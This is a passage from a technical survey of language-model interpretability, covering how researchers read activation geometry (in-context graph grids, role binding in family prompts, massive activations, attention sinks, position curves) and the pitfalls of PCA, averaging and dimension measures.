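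Line wrapping is common in training data, so the result isn't limited to an artificial task, but it comes from one model that outside researchers can't inspect. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applies the same setup to open models and finds features that respond most strongly at particular positions in the line, and that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts line breaks. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeats part of the work on models including Llama 3.1 8B, and its results differ from Anthropic's, so the details of the geometry may differ between models.

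### Intermediate results in a chain of thought

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, each token it writes adds a position, and different intermediate results matter at different positions. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) tracked such results in Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, using 256 logical expressions, each built from 31 operations such as "and" and "or". The model solved the operations in a fixed order and wrote a header, a line of logic and a result for each. It got the final answer right in 99.2% of cases, but in only 59% when it had to answer immediately.

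The fixed format made it possible to compare the same step across all the expressions. Chun and colleagues read layer 20 at the last token of each marker, such as the colon after "Result", just before the model writes "True" or "False". For each operation, they divided the 256 activations into two groups by its correct result and measured how easily a flat boundary could separate them:

α = 2 / N*

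N* is roughly the smallest number of randomly chosen dimensions in which the groups can still be separated. The fewer dimensions this takes, the higher the manifold capacity, α. Unlike a probe, α requires no training.

The capacity for an operation rose sharply just before the model wrote its result and soon fell almost to its baseline. It rose again, less strongly, when the model needed that result for a later operation. The accuracy of linear probes, however, stayed above 90% while the model worked on the next two operations. Chun and colleagues distinguish between information that the model retains, which a probe can find, and information that is ready for use, which also has high capacity.

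The first rise is easy to explain, because the model is about to write "True" or "False" and its activations must differ between the two. The second rise persisted when the model had to write asterisks in place of the logic line, so it doesn't depend on the model repeating the earlier results in its text.

Chun and colleagues suggest that the model clears old results out of the residual stream to make room for new ones. However, the activation at an earlier marker does not change, so the fall in capacity means that the next markers received the old result in a less prominent form. Later tokens can still retrieve the result through attention. The more strongly the model attended to an earlier result it needed, the higher that result's capacity was at the current token (r = 0.72).

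At the last result marker, we should therefore expect high capacity only for the final operation and the two results it combines. A researcher who measured capacity only there could conclude that the model had never represented the other 28 results clearly, although it had done so at each result's own marker.

The same rises and falls appeared when the model judged from a short description whether applicants met a set of criteria, such as a minimum age and income. They also appeared in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and in gpt-oss-20b, which answered less accurately. All these tasks have a fixed structure, so researchers know which result matters at which token. Chun and colleagues have not tested open-ended reasoning, where that would be much harder to determine. They also did not alter the activations to check whether the model needs the high capacity to answer correctly.

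## Graphs and family relations learned from the prompt

Models learn the order of weekdays and numbers during training. The experiments in this section instead use relations given only in the prompt, such as an invented arrangement of words or a made-up family, so the model has to build any structure as it processes the prompt. These prompts usually mention each word or person several times, so researchers must choose which mention to take activations from.

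### Beakers and keys

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) studied BART and T5, older models in which an encoder reads the text and a decoder writes the continuation. In one dataset, the prompt lists the contents of several beakers and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to predict what each beaker contains at the end.

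When the probe used T5's activations at the words that first describe a beaker, it was right for 75.5% of beakers, compared with 62.7% for assuming that nothing had changed. A probe that used the description of a different beaker did barely better than always guessing the most common contents (32.4%). T5 therefore encoded a beaker's state mostly in the activations at its own description. In a second dataset, a text game with doors and keys, this was much less true. Probes on T5 were right for 94.6% of objects when they used the object's own mentions and 93.2% when they used mentions of some other object. Probes did better with an object's last mention than with its first.

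The decoder also relied on these activations. Li and colleagues took a text in which one beaker had been emptied and replaced the activations for the description of a second beaker with those from a text in which the second beaker was empty. T5 then wrote instructions consistent with both beakers being empty 75.4% of the time, compared with at most 37.9% without the replacement.

In both models, the encoder lets every token attend to later ones, so the activations at a beaker's first description can contain information from later instructions. With a causal mask, activations can encode a beaker's final contents only at or after the instruction that determines them, so the result does not carry over directly to the models in the rest of this section.

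### A grid from random walks

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) arranged 16 familiar, unrelated words on a 4 × 4 grid. Each prompt consists only of a random walk on the grid, moving from each word to a horizontal or vertical neighbour, such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane". The model should continue with a neighbour of the last word. Every word is therefore both a concept token and a token at which the model predicts the next word.

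They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B. At each prompt length, they averaged each word's activations over its mentions in the last 50 tokens, then applied PCA to the 16 averages. As the prompt grew, the averages at layer 26 came to form a grid with neighbouring words next to each other. When the prompts instead listed random pairs of neighbours on a ring, the averages came to form a ring. In layer 6, "apple" and "orange" were still close together because of their meanings, but by layer 26 they lay on opposite sides of the ring, matching their positions in the graph used to generate the prompt.

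To measure this without relying on plots, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. The energy fell as the prompt grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. It would also be zero if all words had the same activation, but standardising the activations to exclude this gave similar, though noisier, results.

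They also proved why low energy should make the graph visible. If the activations minimise the energy while remaining spread out over several dimensions, the first principal components are the smoothest patterns on the graph that aren't constant. For four words in a row, the smoothest such pattern is proportional to

0.92, 0.38, −0.38, −0.92

On a 4 × 4 grid, one such pattern varies across the columns and another down the rows, and together they give each word its coordinates. On a ring, the patterns are a sine wave and a cosine wave, as in Karkada and colleagues' explanation of the circle of months. The measured components matched the predicted patterns closely for the grid (cosine similarities of 0.950 and 0.954) and the ring (0.942 and 0.930), but less well for a hexagonal lattice (about 0.75). *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) proves in a theoretical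 model that activations converge to such smooth patterns.

Park and colleagues suggest that the model infers the graph through a process like energy minimisation and then uses the graph to predict valid steps. The theorem doesn't establish this, because anything that makes neighbours similar would produce the same picture.

### Mixing in the previous word

The ICLR Blogposts article *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation for the grid. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information from each token to the next one. Induction heads then find earlier occurrences of the current word and retrieve the word that followed. If "bird" once followed "apple" in a random walk, the circuit predicts "bird" after the next "apple", which is always a valid step.

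The same model gave valid next words a total probability of about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 tokens. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads lowered this to about 0.40, and switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered it to about 0.30. Switching off 32 random heads left it near 0.85. The grid was no longer visible without the previous-token heads, but it remained visible without the induction heads, so a model can have a clear grid and still predict poorly.

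The previous-token heads could create the grid by adding the preceding word, which is always a neighbour in a random walk, to each word's activation. Averaged over many mentions, word i would then have the activation

ẽᵢ = eᵢ + average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of i

where the vectors e are the words' original activations. The ICLR Blogposts article applied this formula once to 16 random vectors, and PCA of the results showed a clear grid.

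A ring of words shows why this works. Random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly perpendicular, so the words start with almost no similarity to each other. Mixing adds half of each immediate neighbour's vector to each word's own. Adjacent words then have a cosine similarity of about 0.67, words two steps apart about 0.17, and words further apart about 0. Although only immediate neighbours were mixed, similarity now depends on distance around the ring, so the leading PCA components are slow waves that place the words on a circle.

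The full grid describes activations averaged over mentions of each word, and the activation at a single mention need not reflect all of that word's neighbours. At any one mention, the previous-token heads add only the neighbour that came just before. The activation at "math" after "plane" should therefore lie between the averages for the two words, and the article reports this pattern in Llama.

One problem for this explanation is that previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, but the grid becomes clear only after many tokens, as the article acknowledges. Averaging doesn't explain the delay. Park and colleagues used a window of at most 50 tokens, so prompts longer than that didn't give them more mentions to average. Repeated mixing over many layers might explain the delay, but the formula describes a single step. Park and colleagues' ring prompts also fit the explanation less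 well, because only the second word of each pair follows a neighbour.

Ransome found in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* that the subspace containing the grid can differ between walks even when the same words occupy the same places. This makes it harder to treat the grid as a fixed map that later layers can use.

### Evidence for more than copying

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* that Llama-3.1-8B both recalls word pairs and infers the graph. They gave it prompts that mix stretches of walks on a grid and a ring, both using the same 16 words. When the prompts contained equal amounts of each, the average activations showed both shapes in perpendicular subspaces. They think an induction circuit would have produced a single blend.

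That inference seems too strong. PCA might still separate the grid from the ring when each word's average contains its neighbours on both, because a pattern that is smooth on one graph is usually not smooth on the other. Applying the mixing formula to random vectors with both graphs at once would test this.

They also patched activations at the final token, using pairs of prompts that end in the same word. Copying the late-layer activation from a grid prompt into a ring prompt almost fully transferred the preference for grid neighbours, including neighbours that had never followed the word in the ring prompt. But those neighbours could have followed it in the grid prompt, so a patch in such late layers may simply have transferred a remembered prediction.

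Steering gives better evidence. Kowalyshyn and colleagues computed the average difference between final-token activations in grid and ring prompts and added it to new ring prompts. This recovered 0.449 of the difference in preference between the two kinds of prompt, while random directions of the same length had almost no effect. Because the same direction is added whatever the current word is, it can't contain a separate list of neighbours for each word. It may instead represent which graph is in use and influence which remembered pairs the model retrieves. Adding it had much less effect for pairs absent from the ring prompt, which is consistent with recall playing an important role.

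A stronger test would require the model to predict transitions it has never seen. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) uses a task in which each place on the grid has several words and the walk shows one of them at random. Two words can therefore belong to neighbouring places without ever having appeared one after the other.

### Using the grid later in the prompt

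Park and colleagues tested whether the grid affects predictions by moving the last word's activation to another word's location in the first two principal components. The top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without the change. Moving the activation in three components raised this to 68%. They describe the grid's causal role as real but incomplete. The model also uses this activation to predict the next word, so these components may encode the predicted neighbours themselves instead of a location from which later layers compute them.

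*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B on walks through grids and lines of words. In one condition, the walk was already part of the model's reply, and the model predicted the next word immediately after it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply, after several special tokens. The models usually chose a valid word in the first condition but struggled in the second, although the graph was at least as clear in their activations.

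An induction circuit would probably have this difficulty. At the last word of the walk, it can search for earlier mentions of that word, but at the start of a reply, the current token belongs to the chat template, so the model must first identify the last word of the walk. The geometry at the word tokens is unaffected, so a study of only those tokens would miss the problem.

Lepori and colleagues also gave the models a walk followed by examples of a rule, such as "move two places down the grid", shown only as pairs of words. The models did poorly overall, reaching about 40% accuracy on 4 × 4 grids. Several exceeded 75% on that grid when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so learning the rule was not the main obstacle. The activations reflected the grid less well at the words in the examples than during the walk. The researchers call the representations learned in context largely "inert".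 GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading reasoning models of 2025, did better on lines but still failed on grids. Their activations are not public, so it is unknown whether they represented the grid internally.

### A new order for the weekdays

When the words already have an order, the new structure can appear alongside it rather than replace it. Park and colleagues put the weekdays on a ring in a scrambled order and averaged activations at the days' own tokens. The first two principal components still showed the normal weekday order, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Even so, with enough examples, the model's predictions followed the new ring.

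David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, stated a new order for the days of the week directly in the prompt, with rules such as "the only valid order is: Wednesday, Monday, ...". They measured activations at the last token before the model's answer and used a rank correlation to compare the distances between the seven days with their distances in the new order and in the normal one. In the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, the correlation was 0.87 with the new order and −0.03 with the normal one.

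The two studies used different models, prompts and measures, but token position also affects the results. David and Fomin examined several positions in the same model and found that the day's own token still had the normal order, while the new order dominated towards the end of the sentence. An analysis of the day token alone would have suggested that the model had largely ignored the instruction. Some prompts asked which day comes next, so a shape at the last token could partly represent the answer. However, the new order also dominated when the prompt only mentioned a day. Replacing one day's activation with another's made the model answer with the second day's successor, though only the larger models did this cleanly. Llama-3.1-8B did not form the new order.

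When a tree was imposed on meaningless tokens, items at the same depth lay together, while parents and children were the farthest apart. The arrangement reflected depth rather than direct links, so closeness in a plot doesn't always indicate a relation in the prompt.

### Alice, Beth and Carol

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) studied how a model stores relations that it has to combine. They tested 11 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families, with about 600 million to 70 billion parameters. The 14 test settings covered family trees, orderings such as age, interactions that promote or inhibit, and equivalence relations. Each prompt stated two relations among three entities. Models above roughly 10 billion parameters could usually infer the unstated relation, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

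Their main prompt reads "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". The model might mark Beth's token with the attribute "has mother Alice", much as it adds facts learned in training at a name's last token. To test this, they ran a second prompt, "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona". In every layer, they replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve", and they call the result a mosaic. They then asked questions while keeping all the stored activations fixed.

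The model named Alice as Eve's mother, but it should have named Daisy if the token carried the attribute "has mother Daisy". It also treated Carol as Eve's daughter and Alice's granddaughter, although the second "Beth" was still in place, so Eve had taken over Beth's role in the whole family. The activations at "Eve" seem to contain her name and a label for the middle person, and the second mention of Beth carries the same label. Qin and colleagues also ruled out simple labels for token positions, because disrupting those hardly changed the answers.

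They then tested whether name and role combine by addition:

activation ≈ vector for the name + vector for the role

If so, subtracting a name's activation in one role from its activation in another cancels the name and leaves the difference between the roles. They computed this difference from two prompts, then added it to one person's activation in a new family and subtracted it from another's. In most settings and models, the model then answered as if those two people had exchanged roles. Because the difference came from prompts with other names, this result is strong evidence that the role vector doesn't depend on who fills the role.

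A role vector could still encode a place in a global coordinate system. Suppose the model numbers each person by generations below Alice. In the first prompt, Beth is at 1 and Carol at 2. If the prompt instead begins "Alice has mother Beth" and keeps the second statement, "Beth has daughter Carol", then Beth is at −1 and Carol, now Alice's sister, is at 0.

Qin and colleagues took the activations for "has daughter Carol" from a prompt where Carol is Alice's sister and inserted them into one where she is Alice's granddaughter. If Carol's token held a coordinate, the model should now call her Alice's sister. If it held only her link to Beth, the model would combine that with Alice's link to Beth when asked, and would still call Carol a granddaughter. The answers generally matched the second prediction, which suggests that the models mainly store pairwise links and combine them when a question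 requires it.

The exceptions were mostly in family trees, where answers shifted towards the relation in the other prompt and sometimes nearly matched it. Activations at the relation words also contained some information about earlier relations. A coordinate system is of little use to the model when there are only three people, so the result may not extend to a grid of 16 words.

A further experiment shows that the stored links need not form one consistent map. Attention uses a key vector from each earlier token, which determines how strongly later tokens attend to it, and a value vector, which is the information they receive. Qin and colleagues identified a small set of values that supply a person's name once the model has found the role. They replaced Alice's values with Daisy's. The model still identified Beth as Alice's daughter, but now identified Daisy as Beth's mother. The two answers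 should have agreed if the model had read both from one family tree.

### Finding facts by order of mention

The mosaics concern the tokens where the prompt states the relations. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, looked at the last token of the question instead. Given a list such as "Alice eats an apple. Bob eats a pear.", he measured how the activation there changes when the question is about Bob instead of Alice. He proposes that in the later middle layers

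activation ≈ part shared by all questions about this list + aₚ

where p is the position of the relevant fact in the list, and the vector aₚ is the same for all lists. For Bob, p is 2, whatever he eats.

On new names, the position of the fact explained 66% of the variation between questions in Qwen2.5-7B, 29% in Gemma-3-4B and 49% in Llama-3.1-8B. The named person, numbered by a fixed place in each set of names, explained none of it. Zhou also used lists like "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", in which Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of cases in each model, the activation was closer to the average for the second fact than for the third.

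To test whether the model uses these vectors, Zhou averaged the change from one position to another over a set of lists, then added that average to the final token in new lists of four facts. Suppose a new list begins "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", and the question is about Petra. Adding the vector for a move from the first fact to the second should change the answer from "buckwheat" to "amaranth". Qwen answered from the intended fact 84.1% of the time, Gemma 53.9% and Llama 36.2%, whereas adding random directions almost never worked. Since the vector came from lists with different foods, it can't have contained the answer and must have changed which fact the model looked up.

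A probe for Freya's food at the final token might therefore fail in these layers even though the model is about to answer correctly. The final token contains only a pointer to the fact, and the food is still at an earlier token. In later layers, the final token contains the answer.

The results of Zhou and of Qin and colleagues may describe two parts of one process, in which the model holds labels at the names and a pointer at the end of the question. The labels in the two studies could also be more alike than they appear. In the example about Alice, the person in the middle of the family is also the second person mentioned, so her role vector might partly encode order of mention. Prompts that state the same family in a different order, such as "Beth has daughter Carol; Alice has daughter Beth", would separate role from order of mention.

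### Whether the grid and the links can coexist

A visible grid can appear even if the model stores only pairs of neighbouring words. In the ring calculation above, each word was combined only with its two neighbours, and PCA still showed the whole ring. A clear grid with low energy therefore doesn't establish whether the model stores or uses the words' coordinates.

The mosaic method could, if applied to larger graphs. Two prompts might begin with the same text about "apple" and "bird" being neighbours. One then extends the row to the right, and the other to the left:

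| Prompt | Row of words | Closer to "egg" |
|---|---|---|
| First | apple – bird – car – egg | bird |
| Second | egg – car – apple – bird | apple |

In both rows, the only neighbour of "egg" is "car". Researchers would take the activations at every mention of "egg" in the second prompt, insert them into the first, and ask the model whether "apple" or "bird" is closer to "egg". If the activations encode only the link to "car", the model should still answer "bird". If they encode a location that the model uses, the answer should change to "apple". Both prompts begin the same way, so the first two words have the same activations in each, and a location from one prompt should have the same meaning in the other.

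A real test would need longer rows or grids, a model that answers such questions correctly without intervention, and a check that the graph is visible in the same activations. The question should also come after the graph, so that the model can't answer just by repeating a remembered pair. If the grid were visible but the answers followed the links, the grid would be a by-product for that task. The results on previous-token heads and family relations make this the more likely outcome, though the exceptions in family trees suggest that some models may also use locations.

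## Shapes produced by position itself and by averaging over positions

Averaging over mentions probably helped to produce the grids of words in the graph experiments, whatever the model stores about the graph. A token's position can also create shapes, even when the text is random. A researcher who analyses activations from many positions together may mistake a shape created by position for a concept, or may overlook a concept because position accounts for most of the variation.

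### The first token

The largest effect occurs at the first token. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few entries in a model's activations are thousands of times larger than the rest. In Llama-2-7B, the largest entry was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. The massive activations always occupied the same two of the model's 4,096 dimensions. They appeared abruptly in layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30.

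Massive activations hardly depend on the text, but the model is much less accurate without them. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set them to zero, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average values instead gave an accuracy of 68.94%. Massive activations therefore work like the constant term in a linear equation.

The first token is a natural place for a constant because, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, no other token ever updates it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out the steps in Llama 2 7B. The first token can attend only to itself, so each early attention layer applies the same fixed matrix to it in every prompt, which turns its vector towards a particular direction s. An early MLP then adds roughly

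λₖ (s · h)²

to dimension k, where h is the activation after normalisation (rescaling to a standard length). The factor λₖ is very large for a few dimensions. Most tokens have almost no component along s and receive little, but the first token receives a huge amount. It stays in the residual stream until one of the last layers adds nearly the exact opposite. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations in first position, and the same tokens rarely did so later in a text. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the trigger to a single entry of the MLP's input, in a dimension that is fixed for each model.

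The first token also attracts a large share of attention, so researchers call it an attention sink. Each layer normalises a vector before attention uses it. The first token's vector has a few huge entries, so normalisation shrinks the others to almost nothing, and attention heads receive nearly the same vector for the first token in every text. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) explains that a head's attention weights must sum to one even when it has nothing useful to copy, so it can default to the first token, from which it copies a vector close to zero.

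Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested whether massive activations cause the sink by removing the first MLP's output at the first token of Llama 3 8B. That token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, and the share of heads that attended strongly to it dropped from at least 85% to zero. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also treats the sink as a consequence of massive activations. However, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained new 7B models with three other kinds of normalisation. The largest entry in their activations was between 92 and 520, compared with 3,818 in the standard model, but the measured strength of the sinks was 42% to 61%, compared with 46%. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) also finds that massive activations and sinks can change independently. Apparently, a model already trained with massive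 activations relies on them to form sinks, whereas a model trained without them forms them by another means. The first token of a new model may therefore still behave differently from the others even if the model has no huge values.

In some models, other tokens have massive activations as well. Sun, Chen and colleagues sorted models by where they occur:

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
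|---|---|
| First token only | GPT-2, Llama-2-13B, MPT |
| First token and the first full stop or line break | Llama-2-7B |
| First token, punctuation, and some words such as "and", "from" and "of" | Llama-2-70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Falcon 40B, Phi-2 |

This affects studies that read activations at full stops. Marks and Tegmark usually gave Llama-2 models a single statement and read the activation at its full stop, which was the first in the text. In the 7B model, that full stop should have massive activations. The largest entry in this model varied between texts with a standard deviation of 141, while 99% of all entries were below about 1.1. If the largest entry varies as much at the full stop, the variation could hide the difference between true and false statements in a plot. A linear probe can ignore the affected dimensions, so probe results are less at risk. The 13B model doesn't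 have this problem, and neither do the patching prompts, in which two other statements came first.

### What one long vector does to PCA

Suppose a text has 100 tokens. The activation at the first has length 1,000, and the other 99 have length 10, average to about zero and are perpendicular to the long one. PCA first subtracts the mean of all 100, which is a hundredth of the long vector. Along the long vector's direction, the first token is then at 990 and each of the others at −10. The squared distances are as follows:

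| Direction | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Along the long vector | 990² + 99 × 10² | 990,000 |
| All other directions together | 99 × 10² | 9,900 |

The first principal component thus captures 99.0% of the variance but only separates the first token from the rest. A plot of the first two components would show one isolated point and a tight clump. If the other 99 tokens formed a circle, its two axes would appear in the second and third components at best, so the plot would show at most one of them.

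The other tokens can't prevent this by being arranged differently. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that, without subtracting the mean, the strongest direction accounts for at least

(M + αR) / (M + R)

of the total, where M is the squared length of the first vector, R is the sum of the other squared lengths, and α runs from 0 to 1 depending on how closely the others align with the first. In the example, M is 1,000,000 and R is 9,900, so the share is at least 99.0% even if α is zero.

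*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* uses two simple remedies. One is to leave out the first token, which loses little because that token's activation can't contain anything about the text that follows. The other is to rescale every activation to length one, so that the first token counts no more than any other.

Neither remedy helps if the concept token is the first token. A researcher might give a model the word "Monday" alone, then "Friday" alone, without the start marker that some models expect. In Llama 2 7B, once massive activations have formed, the vectors of the tokens that have them point in almost the same direction, so most of the difference between the two days would be hard to detect beside what they share. Putting a marker or a few neutral words in front would avoid this.

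### Curves that come from position

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, measured how much of an activation depends on position alone. They took many texts of equal length and split the activation at position t of text c into four parts:

h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

The first part, μ, is the mean over all texts and positions. The position part, pos(t), is the mean over all texts at position t, minus μ. The context part, ctx(c), is the mean over all positions in text c, minus μ. The residual is whatever remains.

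For example, suppose that each activation is a single number, and that one two-token text has activations 1 and 5 while another has 3 and 9. The overall mean is 4.5. The mean at the first position is 2, so the position part there is 2 − 4.5 = −2.5. The mean of the first text is 3, so its context part is 3 − 4.5 = −1.5. The overall mean and these two parts add up to 0.5. The first token of the first text has an activation of 1, so its residual is 0.5.

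In GPT-2, BLOOM, BERT and Llama 2, the position parts traced a smooth, often spiral curve as the position t increased. The curve occupied about 8 to 13 dimensions, out of 768 in GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama 2. In BLOOM, the curve remained when Song and Zhong replaced the text with random tokens, so it can't depend on what the text means.

They also proved that smoothness leads to such a shape. When the similarity between two positions changes smoothly with each position, a few slow waves can reproduce nearly the whole table of similarities. The same mathematics accounts for Karkada and colleagues' curves of months and years, where similarity depends on distance in time. A curve in a PCA plot is therefore weak evidence for a particular concept if the concept's value rises steadily through the text. For example, in a list that counts upwards, what looks like a curve of numbers could be a curve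 of positions. The character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku are less easily confused with position because they restart at every line break, so the same count occurs at many positions.

The size of the position part varies greatly between models. Song and Zhong measured it by dividing its largest singular value, which gives the strength of its strongest direction, by that of the full activations after subtracting μ. The ratio averaged 0.76 to 0.84 across the layers of GPT-2, about 0.3 in BLOOM and 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2. The position and context parts were also nearly perpendicular in GPT-2, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.05, compared with 0.19 to 0.32 in Llama 2. Position is therefore more likely to distort an analysis of GPT-2's activations, but it is also easier to remove without damaging the rest.

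Transformers don't always produce this smooth curve. In a small transformer trained only on addition problems, the similarities between positions changed abruptly, and low-frequency waves explained about 50% of the pattern, compared with 99% in GPT-2. Song and Zhong attribute the smoothness to natural language.

They left out the first token because the attention it receives usually distorts plots. They left out the final layer because they typically found no significant position part there. Presumably, the model no longer needs position information when it is about to predict the next token. Their measurements support the finding about the final layer best for GPT-2, where the ratio fell from 0.48 in layer 11 to 0.075 in layer 12 on one collection of web text. BLOOM and Llama 2 show no comparable fall in the last layer listed.

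The residual contains information as well as noise. If "Monday" occurs once in a text, most of what is specific to that day ends up in the residual at that token. The context part holds what all the tokens of a text share, and it forms clusters by document or topic. Gupta and colleagues removed a shared shift of this general kind when they subtracted the average over seven versions of an excerpt, which revealed seven clusters of weekdays. Most of the structures in the weekday and number experiments would be in the residual, which Song and Zhong say they did not study thoroughly.

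### Position codes in GPT-2 and Llama

GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding before the first layer. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* credits Scherlis and Yedidia with discovering that these vectors form a kind of helix. To see whether the helix survives in the middle layers, the paper averages GPT-2's activations at each position over 128 book passages and over those layers, then plots every pair of the first six principal components. All 15 plots show a clear pattern, so the shape extends over several dimensions.

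This helix is unrelated to the number helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark, but the two could be confused in a model like GPT-2 if larger numbers tended to come later in the prompts. A fixed template such as "14+25=" rules this out because each operand is always at the same position.

Llama uses rotary position encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention heads compare but adds nothing directly to the residual stream. Position can still affect the stream through what attention copies. In LLaMa-7B, early positions formed a long tail leading into a dense cloud of later ones. The tail was visible only in the first few components. It may result from the rotary encoding, or from attention outputs becoming more alike as they average over more tokens, but the plots can't show which.

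The first full stop in a text is another possible cause. It has massive activations in Llama-2-7B, this model's successor, and usually comes early, so averages at early positions would include more of these activations. Consistent with this, Song and Zhong's position part for Llama 2 on web text lies almost entirely along one direction in nearly all the layers they list, even when the first token is left out. Leaving out the first full stop as well would test this explanation.

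### How many directions a cloud needs

Some researchers measure a whole cloud of activations without looking for a particular shape. One such measure is entropy. If pⱼ is the share of the total squared length along the j-th strongest direction, the entropy is

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

Entropy is low when a few directions dominate. Earlier work found that it falls sharply in the middle layers of language models, as if the model compressed the text there.

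Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced much of this fall to the first token. Suppose the 99 short vectors in the 100-token example are also perpendicular to each other. Without the first token, the entropy (with natural logarithms) is 4.60, equivalent to 99 equally strong directions. With it, the entropy is 0.10, or about 1.1 directions, although the other 99 vectors are unchanged. In Llama 3 8B, the entropy normally fell to 0.02 bits, but removing the first MLP's output at the first token kept it at 0.4 to 0.5 bits. A low entropy in the middle layers therefore doesn't imply that the model has compressed the activations at most tokens.

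Intrinsic dimension, the number of directions needed to describe a cloud locally, is less sensitive to one distant point. It can be estimated by counting neighbours. If k tokens lie within some distance of a point and k′ lie within a fraction τ of that distance, then

d = log(k′/k) / log τ

If halving the distance reduces the count from 40 to 10, then d = 2, as on a flat sheet. If it reduces the count from 40 to 5, then d = 3.

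However, the intrinsic dimension still depends on which tokens make up the cloud. Imagine many long texts, each with its own centre somewhere along a straight line. Within a text, the tokens are scattered over a flat disc around the centre, perpendicular to the line:

| Points in the cloud | What varies | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| The average of each text | The centre | 1 |
| All tokens of one text | The place on the disc | 2 |
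| The last token of each text | Both | 3 |

*The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Cheng and colleagues that used one point per text and found a phase of high dimension in models with a causal mask. Vallisa and colleagues instead used all the words of one document at a time, so a peak in dimension in their results may have a different cause.

The study used 539 documents of 1,000 to 1,500 words in four models and estimated a separate dimension for each part of speech. Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B have a causal mask, while ModernBERT and a version of BigBird let tokens draw on both earlier and later text. The dimension for function words such as "the", "it" and "of" generally became high in earlier layers than the dimension for content words such as nouns, and also dropped sooner. In Gemma, it peaked at layers 6 and 11 to 13 for function words,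 and later for nouns and adjectives. The pattern was less regular in Llama, where determiners and pronouns had another peak at layer 19.

To test how distinctive these differences are, Vallisa and colleagues described each of 10,000 tokens only by the geometry around it. For every layer, they recorded the local dimension and how far the token's nearest neighbour had moved away in the first or last layer. A linear classifier then had to separate function words from content words:

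| Features | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All four models | 0.878 | 0.830 |
| Gemma 2 2B only | 0.799 | 0.725 |
| Llama-3.2-3B only | 0.804 | 0.710 |
| All four models, shuffled | 0.593 | 0.389 |

(The paper's main text gives 0.878 as the F1 score, but its tables list that figure as the accuracy.)

Vallisa and colleagues conclude that the geometry encodes a word's grammatical role independently of which word it is. The classifier never received the words, but it may have detected how often they recur. In a document of 1,000 words, "the" occurs dozens of times, and in early layers its nearest neighbours are likely to be other copies of "the". Most nouns recur only a few times. Comparing function and content words that occur equally often would help separate the effect of grammar from that of repetition.

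A single curve of intrinsic dimension for all the tokens of a text mixes groups of tokens whose intrinsic dimension peaks in different layers, so two collections of text could produce different curves just because one contains more function words.

### What an average contains

Pooling has similar problems. In the example with 100 tokens, the first token contributes a vector of length 10 to the average, while the other 99 together contribute one of length about 1 if their directions are unrelated. The averages of two texts with nothing else in common would have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Subtracting the mean over many texts removes most of this shared component, and leaving out the first token avoids it altogether.

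Averaging over positions can also dilute a difference between texts, because the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier activations. Suppose two eight-token statements differ only in their last word, as in "The city of Chicago is in Canada." and the same sentence with "America". Their activations are identical at the first six tokens and can differ only at the last word and the full stop, so averaging over all eight tokens reduces the difference to a quarter of the average over those two. Averaging does less harm when tokens throughout the text express the property, such as its topic, and it can average out irrelevant variation. In a comparison by Goldberg and colleagues, using the strongest tokens worked better than averaging for concepts that concern only part of a text.

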